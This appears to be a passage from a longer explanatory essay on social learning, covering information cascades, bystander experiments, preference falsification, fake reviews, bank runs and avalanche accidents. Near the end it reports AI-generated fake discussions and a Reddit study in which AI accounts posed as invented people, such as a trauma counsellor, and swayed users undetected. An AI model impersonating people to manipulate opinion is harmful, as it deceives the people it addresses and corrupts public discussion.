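People often face the same choice repeatedly and learn more about it each time. Even someone working alone will eventually get it right, so the speed of learning is what matters. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, models a network whose members receive new private evidence in every round and see what their neighbours did in the round before. He measures the speed of learning by the exponential rate at which a person's chance of a mistake shrinks.

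Brandl proves that when people in a network see only one another's actions, the slowest learner's speed has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the size of the network. If each new piece of evidence is right 75% of the time, that limit is 0.549, compared with a rate of 0.144 for a person working alone. Four people who show one another their evidence learn at 0.576, four times as fast as one person alone and faster than the slowest member of even a million-person network whose members see only actions.

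The limit exists because people inform others only if they sometimes act on their own evidence when it disagrees with the crowd, but to make few mistakes, they must nearly always go along with a crowd that is probably right. Brandl's limit holds even if a planner tells everyone how to behave. Some members of the group can learn much faster, but only if others do worse. For example, half the group could always act on their latest piece of evidence and never learn, while the other half pooled what those actions revealed.

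### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory by paying groups of six students for correct guesses in the urn-guessing game. In the basic version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses gave players enough reason to ignore their own ball. Some of these cascades led players to guess wrong, as the theory predicts. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, also observed substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming.

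The theory has done less well on the details. March and Ziegelmeyer (2009) summarise the later experiments in *Behavioral Social Learning*. Cascades start later than predicted, and players often break short ones when their own evidence points the other way, even if that evidence is weak. When a wrong cascade breaks, the next one is often right. But even players with unusually good evidence don't break long cascades, and people become more confident that a cascade is right the longer it lasts.

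That growing confidence would be a mistake if everyone behaved like Kira. But the players know, or could guess, that some of the others stick to their own evidence. Each person who joins is then slightly more likely to have had evidence in favour, so a long run is better evidence than a short one. In the simple model, the hundredth person in a cascade is as easy to sway as the third, but real cascades don't seem to work that way.

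People may still fail to notice how little evidence a copied consensus provides. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2023) describes experiments by Xie and Hayes in which several informants all named the same urn. Participants trusted the informants just as much when each had heard the previous answers as when all had answered privately. When the experimenters showed people both arrangements and asked which was more informative, a quarter had no preference and the rest split about evenly. Perhaps participants assumed that informants who heard earlier answers would still mostly rely on their own evidence.

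### Songs, votes and kidneys

Cascades are harder to study outside the laboratory because each one happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), got round this by letting the same situation play out several times. They set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were in one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how many people in their world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

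In the worlds with visible counts, the most popular songs were further ahead of the rest and harder to predict. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity. One song that ranked 26th among people who couldn't see the counts came first in one world and 40th in another. Still, the songs people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well.

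In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity or unpopularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

These experiments show that small early differences can grow into large ones, but they don't show cascades in the strict sense. Visitors could listen to a song before downloading it, so they were still using their own judgement. The counts also influenced which songs they tried, and someone may enjoy a song more when others like it. There is no right answer about which song is best, beyond what people choose on their own.

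Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of a single vote in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). Over five months, they randomly assigned each of 101,281 new comments on a news-sharing website one vote up, one vote down or no vote as soon as it appeared. The first person to see a comment was 32% more likely to vote for it if it had received the artificial vote up, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. An artificial vote down had no lasting effect on the rating because other readers corrected it.

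The votes were random, so the quality of the comments can't explain the difference. The simple cascade model can't explain why only the positive votes had a lasting effect, because it gives equal weight to evidence for and against an option. Readers may have been more suspicious of negative votes, or more willing to defend a stranger than to attack one.

In the United States, organ procurement organisations offer a deceased donor's kidney to patients on a waiting list in order, so a patient far down the list can infer that those above have turned it down. In *The Sound of Silence* (2010), Juanjuan Zhang fitted a statistical model to transplant records and found that earlier refusals made later patients more inclined to refuse, despite the shortage of kidneys. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite her research as evidence that patients refuse good kidneys because others have done so.

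This evidence is less secure than evidence from a randomised experiment. A kidney that many people have refused may have faults that the records don't mention, and it deteriorates over time. But a patient may also refuse a kidney for reasons that don't apply to the next person, such as a poor match or a temporary illness. In Zhang's simulation, patients who knew why others had refused a kidney made better use of the available kidneys.

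## When is other people's calm poor evidence of safety?

In a cascade, people copy what others have done. People can also copy one another's inaction, so a whole group can go wrong without anyone acting first. Latané and Darley studied this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) by sending smoke through a wall vent into a small room where students were filling in a questionnaire.

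Among students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two confederates who ignored it. When three ordinary students sat together, at least one of them reported it in three of the eight groups (38%). In the other five groups, no one did, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

The confederates were acting, so the second result shows only how strongly two calm strangers can discourage a person from raising the alarm. The third result is more surprising because nobody in those groups had been told to look calm. Any of the three people could have raised the alarm, yet the groups did so half as often as one person alone.

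### What three calm people are worth

Suppose Lena smells something burning in a corridor and thinks there is a 20% chance the building is on fire. She sees three people working quietly behind a glass door. They are better placed than she is to notice a fire, so their calm, like the flight attendant's, should reassure her somewhat.

The smoke experiment gives a rough idea of how much people's reactions depend on one another. A person alone stayed quiet 25% of the time. If three people reacted independently, all three would stay quiet only 0.25³, or 1.6%, of the time, but the groups of three stayed quiet 62% of the time. The table assumes that people always stay quiet when nothing is wrong.

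| What Lena sees | Chance of seeing it if there is a fire | Her estimate of the danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One calm person, alone | 25% | 6% |
| Three calm people who react independently | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Three calm people who behave like the groups in the experiment | 62% | 13% |

Lena should lower her estimate of the risk only from 20% to about 13%, which is still high enough to justify opening the door and asking. If she treats the three people's reactions as independent, she will wrongly conclude that the building is almost certainly safe. Their calm is also weaker evidence than the calm of one person alone, who has nobody else to take a cue from.

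These figures assume that office workers near a fire would behave like students near a smoking vent. The experiment had only eight groups, so the true rate of silence could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, which would put Lena's final estimate between 6% and 19%. If groups also raised the alarm over nothing one time in five, their calm would be even weaker evidence of safety, and her estimate should still be about 16%. All of these estimates are far above 0.4%.

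The students in the room may have made the mistake Lena is in danger of making. Each could see two calm companions. A student who first thought there was a 20% chance of fire, and who treated their calm as two independent judgments, would have lowered his estimate to about 1.5%. Staying in his seat would then have been reasonable. But their judgments weren't independent, because his companions were looking at him and drawing the same conclusion.

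Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people misread one another because each assumes the others' behavior shows what they privately think. The first person in a cascade at least acts on her own evidence, whereas perhaps nobody in the smoke-filled room did.

### Three reasons for sitting still

Misreading other people's calm is only one possible explanation. A student might have suspected a fire but feared looking foolish, which would be normative influence. Or he might have thought reporting the smoke was no more his job than anyone else's, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

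Students who had stayed put told Latané and Darley afterwards that they had not thought the smoke came from a fire. Some had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. This supports the first explanation, since a student who was merely embarrassed would still have thought there might be a fire. It is not decisive, because someone who has just sat in a smoky room may find it easier to say "I thought it was steam" than "I was afraid of looking silly".

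Darley and Latané isolated the third explanation in another experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put each student alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. Later he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went silent.

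In an experiment by Darley and Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Among those who believed that only they could hear him, 85% went for help before his voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The students could not see or hear how anyone else was reacting, so they could not have misread the others' calm. They also had little reason to fear the other listeners' opinion, although Darley and Latané thought they were worried about overreacting and spoiling the experiment. Leaving the task to others, or assuming that someone had already acted, seems to have been enough to hold people back.

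The man having the seizure would need only one person to come. If each of n listeners independently goes for help with probability P, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. By the time his voice cut out, that chance would have been 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra listeners almost exactly offset each one's lower chance of acting, but help would have come later with more listeners. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had acted, while nobody who believed four others were listening had.

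In the smoke experiment, by contrast, three people together did much worse than one person alone. The two emergencies were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that seeing others sit still made people less likely to act, beyond the effect of leaving the task to someone else. The comparison can't separate misreading from embarrassment, because both depend on people being in the same room. In later work, Latané and Darley used cameras and monitors so that some participants could only see another person and others could only be seen. Each arrangement reduced helping, and combining them reduced it more, so all three explanations are probably partly right.

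Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) propose a fourth, arguing that the presence of other bystanders makes a person's own distress worse and that some people then freeze or withdraw by reflex. The students who failed to report the seizure fit this description. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms when the experimenter came in, and they seemed more upset than those who had gone for help. Darley and Latané took this as a sign that the students were still deciding what to do. On either account, these students were distressed but did nothing, so an onlooker judging only by their actions would have thought them unconcerned.

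People may also misjudge why they did not act. The students who thought others were listening said this had not affected them, and most of Sherif's subjects had similarly said that their companions had not influenced them.

### Does a crowd help or hinder?

Darley and Latané began this research after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The *New York Times* reported that at least 38 neighbours had watched the attack without calling the police. However, *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) cites later research which found that the press may have misrepresented the case, and says it is unclear whether any neighbour heard her and failed to raise the alarm.

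The experimental evidence doesn't depend on the story. In a 1981 review that Barleben and O'Mahony describe, Latané and Steve Nida found that in 48 of 56 comparisons, people helped more often when alone than in groups. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. This is a moderate effect, enough, for example, to lower the share of people who help from 75% to roughly 63%.

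The bystander effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, when an attacker was present and when helping meant risking physical harm. Fischer and colleagues think this is because people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. Another reason is that other bystanders can help against an attacker. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The unresponsive bystander* (2006), Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues found that a second bystander reduced helping when the danger was low but not when it was high.

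The effect was also smaller when the other bystanders were ordinary participants than when they were confederates acting passive. Confederates show no concern, while ordinary people may look up, frown or exchange a glance. Experiments with confederates therefore probably exaggerate how misleading a real crowd's calm is, though the eight groups of three students show that a crowd's calm can mislead even without actors.

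In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 street-camera clips of real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for example by making calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four of them intervened. The rate of intervention did not differ significantly between the three cities, even though people consider central Cape Town much less safe.

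Some of this high rate may be due to how the researchers chose and scored the clips. Earlier estimates, from police files and from observers in bars, ranged from 11% to 74%. Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming open-handed gesture as an intervention. All their clips came from city centres with many bars, and camera operators may have been more likely to notice and keep filming conflicts that drew other people in. However, the clips had no sound, so the researchers missed anyone who shouted at the fighters to stop or phoned the police.

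In street fights, each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%. This contradicts the essay *Bystander Apathy*, which defines the bystander effect as larger groups being less likely to act "not just individually, but collectively", although that definition does fit the smoke experiment.

The bystanders may still have influenced one another. If each had independently had the same chance of intervening, a little under one in four, every additional bystander would have raised the odds of help by at least 30%. The observed increase was smaller, which suggests that people in bigger crowds each did less. But conflicts that attract big crowds may differ in other ways, and Philpot and colleagues did not test whether individuals would have been more likely to help alone.

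People can also leave a task to others when everyone can see it is urgent. In *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* (2024), people were less willing to run for help or fetch a defibrillator when others were present, and less willing to help if they thought someone more competent was there. The presence of others did not reduce their willingness to use the defibrillator, but few were willing to do that in any case. Participants were describing what they would do, and their answers don't entirely match what Darley and Latané observed. All five women who thought the other listener was a medically experienced student still went for help.

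### Clear and ambiguous danger

Anyone who sees two men punching each other knows it is a fight, but the students in the smoke experiment had to work out what they were seeing, so they had a reason to look at how other people reacted.

Misreading other people's calm does more harm when the evidence of danger is weak. The student with a 20% suspicion of fire lowered it to 1.5% after seeing two calm companions. If he had seen flames and been 99.9% sure, the same mistaken inference would have left him 98% sure, and it would have done no harm.

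Other people's calm is weaker evidence of safety when a situation is ambiguous, because they are unsure too and may be watching for someone else to react. Yet people rely on others more when they are unsure, as Cialdini argued and later experiments confirmed.

Other people's calm is poor evidence of safety only when they know no more than the person watching them. A flight attendant who has heard hundreds of thuds can judge a new one without studying the passengers' faces, so the attendant's calm is better evidence than theirs.

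### Fires, alarms and evacuations

People in emergencies are more responsive to information, and more inclined to help one another, than people once commonly assumed. According to the UK government's *Appendix B1 Resident decision making*, a review of research on high-rise housing, the belief that people in a burning building would panic lasted until the 1980s but has few defenders now.

A bigger problem is that people are slow to leave. Farid Wajdi Akashah, a fire-safety specialist at University Malaya, says in The Star's *The alarms that cried wolf* (2026) that most people who hear an alarm check the corridor, ask neighbours or call security before deciding what to do. He considers this completely normal, but people who wait too long risk being trapped.

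Asking a neighbour what she knows is much better than watching her, because someone who only sees her standing in her doorway can't tell whether she knows anything. If asked, she might share private information, such as that she smelled smoke ten minutes ago. Or she might say "I've no idea, I was waiting to see what you did", which would show that her calm was no evidence of safety.

In *Social influence during the initial phase of a fire evacuation* (2009), Nilsson and Johansson analysed unannounced evacuations of a cinema and found that people influenced one another more when the alarm was unclear or uninformative, and when they were closer together. Nilsson, Johansson and Frantzich (2008) found that social influence was also essential in a road tunnel, both to drivers' decisions to leave their vehicles and to their choice of exit.

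In another tunnel experiment, *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* (2018), a bus stopped halfway through and artificial smoke surrounded it. The passengers talked about the smoke, and some became nervous, but they stayed in their seats, even when a siren began to sound. The first nine got up, in a group of four and a group of five, only when a recorded voice told them to leave. The next few followed 23 seconds later.

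Those passengers looked much like the students in the smoke-filled room, but they knew they were taking part in an evacuation experiment, so they may have waited because they expected someone to tell them when to start. The voice message removed any doubt about what the siren meant, and it also told everyone what to do, so nobody had to worry about looking nervous.

*Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of research on how people judge the danger from a fire, describes two ways in which passive companions may keep someone in a building. Their calm may make the danger seem smaller, or it may lead the person to set aside their own judgement of it. According to the review, seeing people leave may also make the danger seem greater. The first person to leave can therefore help get others out of a real fire, but can also set off an unnecessary evacuation.

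How well other people's calm indicates safety depends partly on who they are. According to *Agent-based models of social behaviour and communication in evacuations* (2023), a review of computer simulations, people in ambiguous emergencies look for information especially from those they already know and like, and members of their own group particularly influence whether they flee. A friend's calm may be easier to read than a stranger's, since people often know how their friends behave when worried. But friends who arrived together have probably seen and heard the same things, so several calm friends may be little better evidence than one. Most of the simulations left out such ties, and only four of the articles reviewed based one person's influence on another on an existing relationship.

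There is less evidence on evacuation than on helping. Kinateder and Warren (2016) note in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* that very few controlled experiments have studied how people influence one another when leaving a building. Some researchers now use virtual reality because it is hard to frighten people convincingly without putting them at risk.

### Applying the experiment to larger risks

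The writer Jacob Falkovich applied the smoke experiment to COVID-19 in his late February 2020 essay *Seeing the Smoke*. He argued that people were slow to prepare because they took their cue from others who seemed unworried, and because they didn't want to look strange. He was right about the danger, but that is only weak evidence for his reasoning, because people would have forgotten the essay if the virus had died out. Someone who always discounts other people's calm will also prepare for many outbreaks that come to nothing.

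Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made a similar argument in 2017 about artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He thought a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too. He argued that no development in AI would make concern about AI acceptable in the same way, so people who waited for such a signal would wait until it was too late. According to a related argument on the forum LessWrong, people can dismiss a danger without any fear of embarrassment, because they see hardly anyone serious working on it and conclude that it can't be important. That inference is reasonable if the others have looked into the danger, but nearly worthless if they are making the same inference.

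Katja Grace (2021) doubts that even fire alarms work as Yudkowsky supposed. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a ringing alarm, people sitting with calm actors still didn't leave. She thinks fear of embarrassment slows a group down but doesn't stop it from acting. As evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few risk looking foolish, which makes it easier for others to speak up. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. This fits Grace's account better than the idea that everyone sits still, but the question covered every kind of worry, including jobs and privacy. Most of the rise also came soon after a conspicuous event, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

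## When is common behaviour a poor guide to what you should do?

A crowd can be wrong because its members have copied one another in a cascade, or because each has mistaken the others' silence for calm. They may also be doing something they don't believe in, or something they were paid to do. Their actions may themselves create the danger. Or their behaviour may be sensible for people like them but little help to someone in a different position.

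### People who hide what they think

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called the first of these problems preference falsification: publicly expressing a view or preference that one does not hold, because of social pressure. The pressure can come from neighbours and colleagues as well as from a government. In his review of the book for The New Republic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites the Soviet Writers' Union, which voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak for *Doctor Zhivago* even though its members widely admired both him and the novel.

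Suppose 99% of a leader's admirers clap at his speeches, and so do 95% of the people who dislike him. Seeing a man clap multiplies the odds that he is an admirer by only 99/95, or about 1.04, which is almost no evidence. Seeing him not clap is much stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds that he dislikes the leader by 5.

Public support of this kind can look solid and then vanish, as Kuran (1989) modelled in *Sparks and prairie fires*. In the model, each person sides publicly with either the government or the opposition. People gain more socially from joining a large camp than a small one, but they find it uncomfortable to say what they don't believe. They ignore their effect on who governs because one voice makes hardly any difference. Someone who dislikes the government will therefore keep quiet until the opposition looks big enough, and the more they dislike the government, the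 smaller the opposition they will join.

Suppose ten people all dislike their government. One is willing to protest alone. The other nine will join once 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 people, respectively, are already protesting. Nobody joins the first protester, so the government seems to have 90% support. Then, after a bad week, one of the two people who were waiting for two protesters becomes willing to join just one. She joins, which brings in the other person who was waiting for two, and each new protester brings in the next until all ten are protesting. The government's apparent support has fallen from 90% to zero, though private opinion has hardly changed.

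Kuran uses the model to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the campaign against him from exile, privately told his associates that the Shah would put down the revolt. The model fits these facts, but other explanations might too. Kuran deliberately studied only revolutions that people had failed to foresee. A revolution can also surprise people because opinion really does change fast, or because nobody knows whether the army will shoot.

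Sunstein doubts that people's private views are always their true ones. People form their private opinions partly from what others say in public, and a racist who is ashamed of his racism may speak up for equality because, on reflection, he thinks it is right. Kuran argues that views nobody dares to express can die out, since later generations never hear them. People may then sincerely believe what their grandparents only pretended to believe. Their honest survey answers would match what they say in public, but the belief would be no better supported than before.

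### People who enforce a rule they dislike

People who obey an unpopular rule sometimes also punish others for breaking it. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) suggest in *The Emperor's Dilemma* that they do this to look sincere. A man who only pretends to admire an incomprehensible scholar may worry that real admirers will notice he is pretending. Sneering at people who don't admire the scholar is an easy way to seem genuine, and it frightens other pretenders into doing the same.

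Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 people on a grid, each of whom could see only their eight nearest neighbours. Five were true believers in a rule, who always obeyed it and pressed others to obey if they saw enough people breaking it. The other 995 privately opposed the rule, with conviction between 0 and 0.38. The social pressure on an opponent was the share of neighbours pressing for the rule minus the share pressing against it. An opponent obeyed if this pressure exceeded his conviction, and also began pressing others to obey if it exceeded his conviction by more than 0.125, the equivalent of one extra neighbour.

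The rule almost always took over when the five believers lived next to one another, but it did not spread when they lived far apart. An opponent with three believers among his neighbours, and nobody pressing the other way, feels pressure of 3/8, or 0.375. He will start pressing others if his conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of opponents. His neighbours then feel pressure from both him and the believers, and the rule spreads outwards. Once everyone nearby is obeying, the believers can stop pressing, because the opponents now keep the rule going by themselves.

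The same five believers had no effect when everyone could see everyone else. People in the model press for a rule they dislike only if more than an eighth of the people they can see already do so, and five people in a thousand is far below that share. Random ties between distant neighbourhoods also made these takeovers less likely. So people in a small, close-knit place might seem to agree strongly and sincerely on something that hardly any of them believe.

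A simulation can show only that this is possible. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy looked for it at a wine tasting with 52 students (*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, 2009). All three samples came from the same bottle, but the experimenters had added vinegar to one. Each student first saw ratings that seemed to come from four other tasters, but a computer generated them. These simulated tasters praised one of the two identical samples, and most rated the other below the sample with vinegar. A fifth simulated taster, who went last, gave the identical samples the same grade.

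Just over half of the students marked down the sample that the four tasters had disliked. The students then graded the other tasters' ability. Those who had gone along with the majority rated its members above the lone dissenter when the grades were public, but below the dissenter when the grades were secret. The other students rated the dissenter higher either way.

That is what the theory predicts, but only 27 students had gone along with the majority, and they were split between the public and secret conditions. Another 22% of students rated the unpopular sample above its twin, so many of the differences in rating were probably noise, and some of the 27 may not have been conforming.

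### Misjudging the neighbours in Riyadh

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested whether people misjudge one another's views by asking 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh what they thought and what they believed others thought. The men came in groups of thirty from the same part of the city, and on average each knew about half of the others in the room. Answering anonymously on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess, and the average guess was 63%.

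Part of this gap may come from careless guessing. When the right answer is 87%, a guess can be at most 13 points too high but up to 87 points too low, so careless guesses will be too low on average. But the men also seem to have had little information to base their guesses on. In a later national survey, men who often discussed the subject with male friends and relatives made only small errors, while those who rarely did made large ones.

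Bursztyn and colleagues showed half of the men, chosen at random, how their group had really answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the results, 32% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of the others. Among men who had not guessed too high, seeing the results raised the share from 21% to 34%. Among men who had guessed too high, the share did not change significantly, although the difference between these two effects could be due to chance.

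The researchers telephoned the men three to five months later.

| What the men reported | Had not seen the results | Had seen the results |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess at support among neighbours | 44% | 57% |

The difference in employment was small enough to be due to chance. The other differences are based on what the men reported, and those who had learned that their neighbours approved may have been more willing to admit that their wives were looking for work.

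A second experiment relied less on what people said. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either making calls from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to about 33%. According to the company's records, the share who turned up and did the work there rose from 15% to about 26%.

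In the national survey, only 4% of the men had a wife who worked outside the home, so anyone judging by common behaviour would have badly underestimated how many men found it acceptable. The men had agreed only that women should be allowed to take such jobs, which doesn't show that most wanted their own wives to. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh and largely confirms that people underestimate support for women's work, but the patterns were markedly different when the questions were about how that work affects the family.

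### Crowds that somebody has staged

The men in Riyadh at least had real neighbours. A seller who buys reviews can invent satisfied customers, and a government can invent supporters.

Suppose 80% of genuine reviews of good kettles are positive, compared with 40% of genuine reviews of bad ones. A shopper who starts out 50% sure that a kettle is good sees five reviews, all positive. If the reviews are genuine and independent, they multiply the odds that the kettle is good by 2⁵, or 32, so she should be 97% sure. But if a quarter of sellers of bad kettles buy all their reviews, and sellers of good kettles never do, she should be only 56% sure.

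With these dishonest sellers in the market, she should be about 96% sure that the kettle is bad if all twenty reviews are positive, because even a good kettle would almost certainly have received at least one negative review. If a quarter of the people who sell good kettles also cheat, she can learn almost nothing from a perfect score.

Sellers of both good and poor products buy fake reviews. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. Some of the sellers' products already had many reviews and high ratings. The purchased reviews raised sales. After the sellers stopped buying them, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that most of the products were poor.

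In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Jesper Akesson and colleagues had about 10,000 people in Britain choose among five equally priced products on an imitation of Amazon. Those who saw fake praise for the worst product were more likely to choose it. The researchers estimated the loss to shoppers at about 12 cents for every dollar spent, and found that a short lesson about fake reviews reduced it by 44%.

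Coordinated political accounts have had less obvious effects. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users before and after the 2016 election and examined which posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency could have reached them. They found no meaningful relationship between this exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Most people may have seen too few of these posts to mistake them for public opinion.

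AI makes fake accounts cheaper to run. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of users, probably in China, who had generated both social media posts and replies to them, making the posts appear to have started a real discussion. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voices of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. According to a draft that the researchers decided not to publish, these comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones, and no forum user said they suspected that AI had written them. Because the accounts argued individually, the experiment shows that AI can pass for a member of a crowd, but not how much an artificial crowd would sway people.

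### When the crowd creates the danger

The simple cascade models leave out bank runs. *Rational herding in financial economics* (Devenow and Welch, 1996) summarises Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model of bank runs. In the model, a bank puts its depositors' money into long-term projects, loses some of it if it has to sell the projects early, and pays depositors in the order they arrive.

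Suppose a hundred people have each deposited £100 in a small bank. The bank keeps £2,000 in cash and lends out £8,000. The loans will bring in £8,800 in a year, but selling them today would raise only 60% of what the bank lent. Each depositor can take out £100 today or wait a year and share whatever is left with the others who waited.

| Number who ask for their money today | Each of them gets | Each person who waits gets |
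|---|---|---|
| 20 | £100 | £110 |
| 30 | £100 | £99.52 |
| 50 | £100 | £66 |
| 68 | £100 | nothing |
| 100 | £100 for the first 68, nothing for the rest | nobody waits |

Suppose twenty of a bank's hundred depositors need their money today whatever happens. If the other eighty expect one another to wait, each does best to wait. If they expect at least thirty people to withdraw, each does best to withdraw too, as early as possible. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. In a full run, the depositors get £6,800 between them instead of £10,800, even though nobody has learned anything bad about the loans.

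A woman who sees a long queue outside this bank should therefore join it, even if she thinks everyone in it is wrong about the loans. Her reason is that the withdrawals could leave the bank unable to pay her, not that the queue is evidence of bad loans. Deposit insurance removes this threat, since an insured depositor gets the same amount however many others withdraw.

Silicon Valley Bank in California suffered a run of this kind in 2023. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed to raise capital. The US government insured deposits only up to $250,000 per customer, which left about 94% of the bank's deposits uninsured. Many belonged to start-ups that shared the same investors, and some of those investors told them to move their money. On Thursday, depositors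 withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the total. They were trying to take out another $100 billion on Friday, when regulators closed the bank.

Each company had good reason to withdraw its money, because a company that stayed had little to gain and risked being unable to pay its staff the following week. Together they brought down a bank that might have survived if they had all waited, and its shareholders lost their investment. The depositors who stayed lost nothing, because the government decided over the weekend to protect all deposits, but nobody could have counted on that on Thursday.

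Silicon Valley Bank's real losses on its bonds contributed to the run, along with depositors' fear that others would withdraw their money. Economists have found it hard to separate these two causes in earlier runs as well. Devenow and Welch cite conflicting studies on whether runs start largely at random or in response to information that could have been used to predict them.

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that following others can also become less attractive when crowding lowers the payoff. If a thousand drivers take the same back road to avoid a traffic jam, they create another one.

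Professional investors may have reasons to follow one another that don't apply to other people. Devenow and Welch describe models in which managers copy their rivals to protect their reputations, because a manager who loses money along with everyone else can blame the market. They also cite evidence that New England banks put off setting aside enough money to cover bad loans for many quarters, until one bank did so and almost all the others immediately followed. A saver who copies such a manager takes on the same risk but gains nothing from being able to blame the market.

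### When other people's experience doesn't apply

A man on holiday sees villagers walking across a frozen lake in March, as they have done for generations, and decides to drive his van across. The villagers are sincere and know the lake well, but ice that holds a walker may not hold a van. Recent winters may also have been warmer than those in which the custom began. As in the evolutionary models of changing environments, a habit can remain common for a while after it has stopped working. Even when the ice is dangerous, most people who cross it arrive safely, so the crossings he sees don't show that it is safe.

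Rare dangers are especially hard to learn about by watching others. Suppose a group crossing a certain slope has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off an avalanche on an ordinary day and a 1 in 50 chance on a bad day. A skier thinks today is equally likely to be either. She then watches twenty groups cross safely. Twenty safe crossings would happen 98% of the time on an ordinary day and 67% of the time on a bad one, so she should still think there is about a 40% chance that today is bad. Her estimate of the risk of crossing should fall only from about 1 in 95 to 1 in 115.

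People who ignore the danger will usually have a good safety record. A group that crosses the slope on ten bad days has an 82% chance of crossing safely all ten times.

*Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (McCammon, 2004) examines why even people with avalanche training go onto plainly dangerous slopes. A friend of McCammon's had died on one, ten minutes after the friend's group met another party heading for the same pass. McCammon studied the records of 715 accidents in the United States between 1972 and 2003 and counted how many of seven warning signs were present in each, such as recent heavy snow, other avalanches nearby or an official warning. Almost three-quarters of the accidents happened despite at least three of these signs.

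Overall, groups that had met other people before the accident had gone ahead despite more warning signs than groups that had met nobody. Groups with formal avalanche training had accepted significantly more danger if they had met others, but groups without it had accepted slightly less.

This may not have been social proof. In *Evidence of Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, McCammon (2002) listed social proof among the rules of thumb he thought had influenced victims. In the later paper he referred instead to social facilitation, meaning that confident people take more risks when others are around. A skier showing off to strangers isn't treating them as evidence that the slope is safe.

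A more serious problem is that McCammon had no comparison group. His records covered only accidents, so he couldn't tell how many groups had met other people, seen the same warning signs and either turned back or got home safely. At least 63% of the accidents happened in well-travelled areas. If 80% of all trips were to such areas, those areas would be safer per trip than the rest.

McCammon's pattern could have appeared even if meeting other people didn't change anyone's mind. As he notes, heavy use may make the snow on popular slopes more stable. Avalanches there would then require worse conditions, so accidents would involve more warning signs. This doesn't explain why untrained groups showed the opposite pattern, but that result was only marginally significant.

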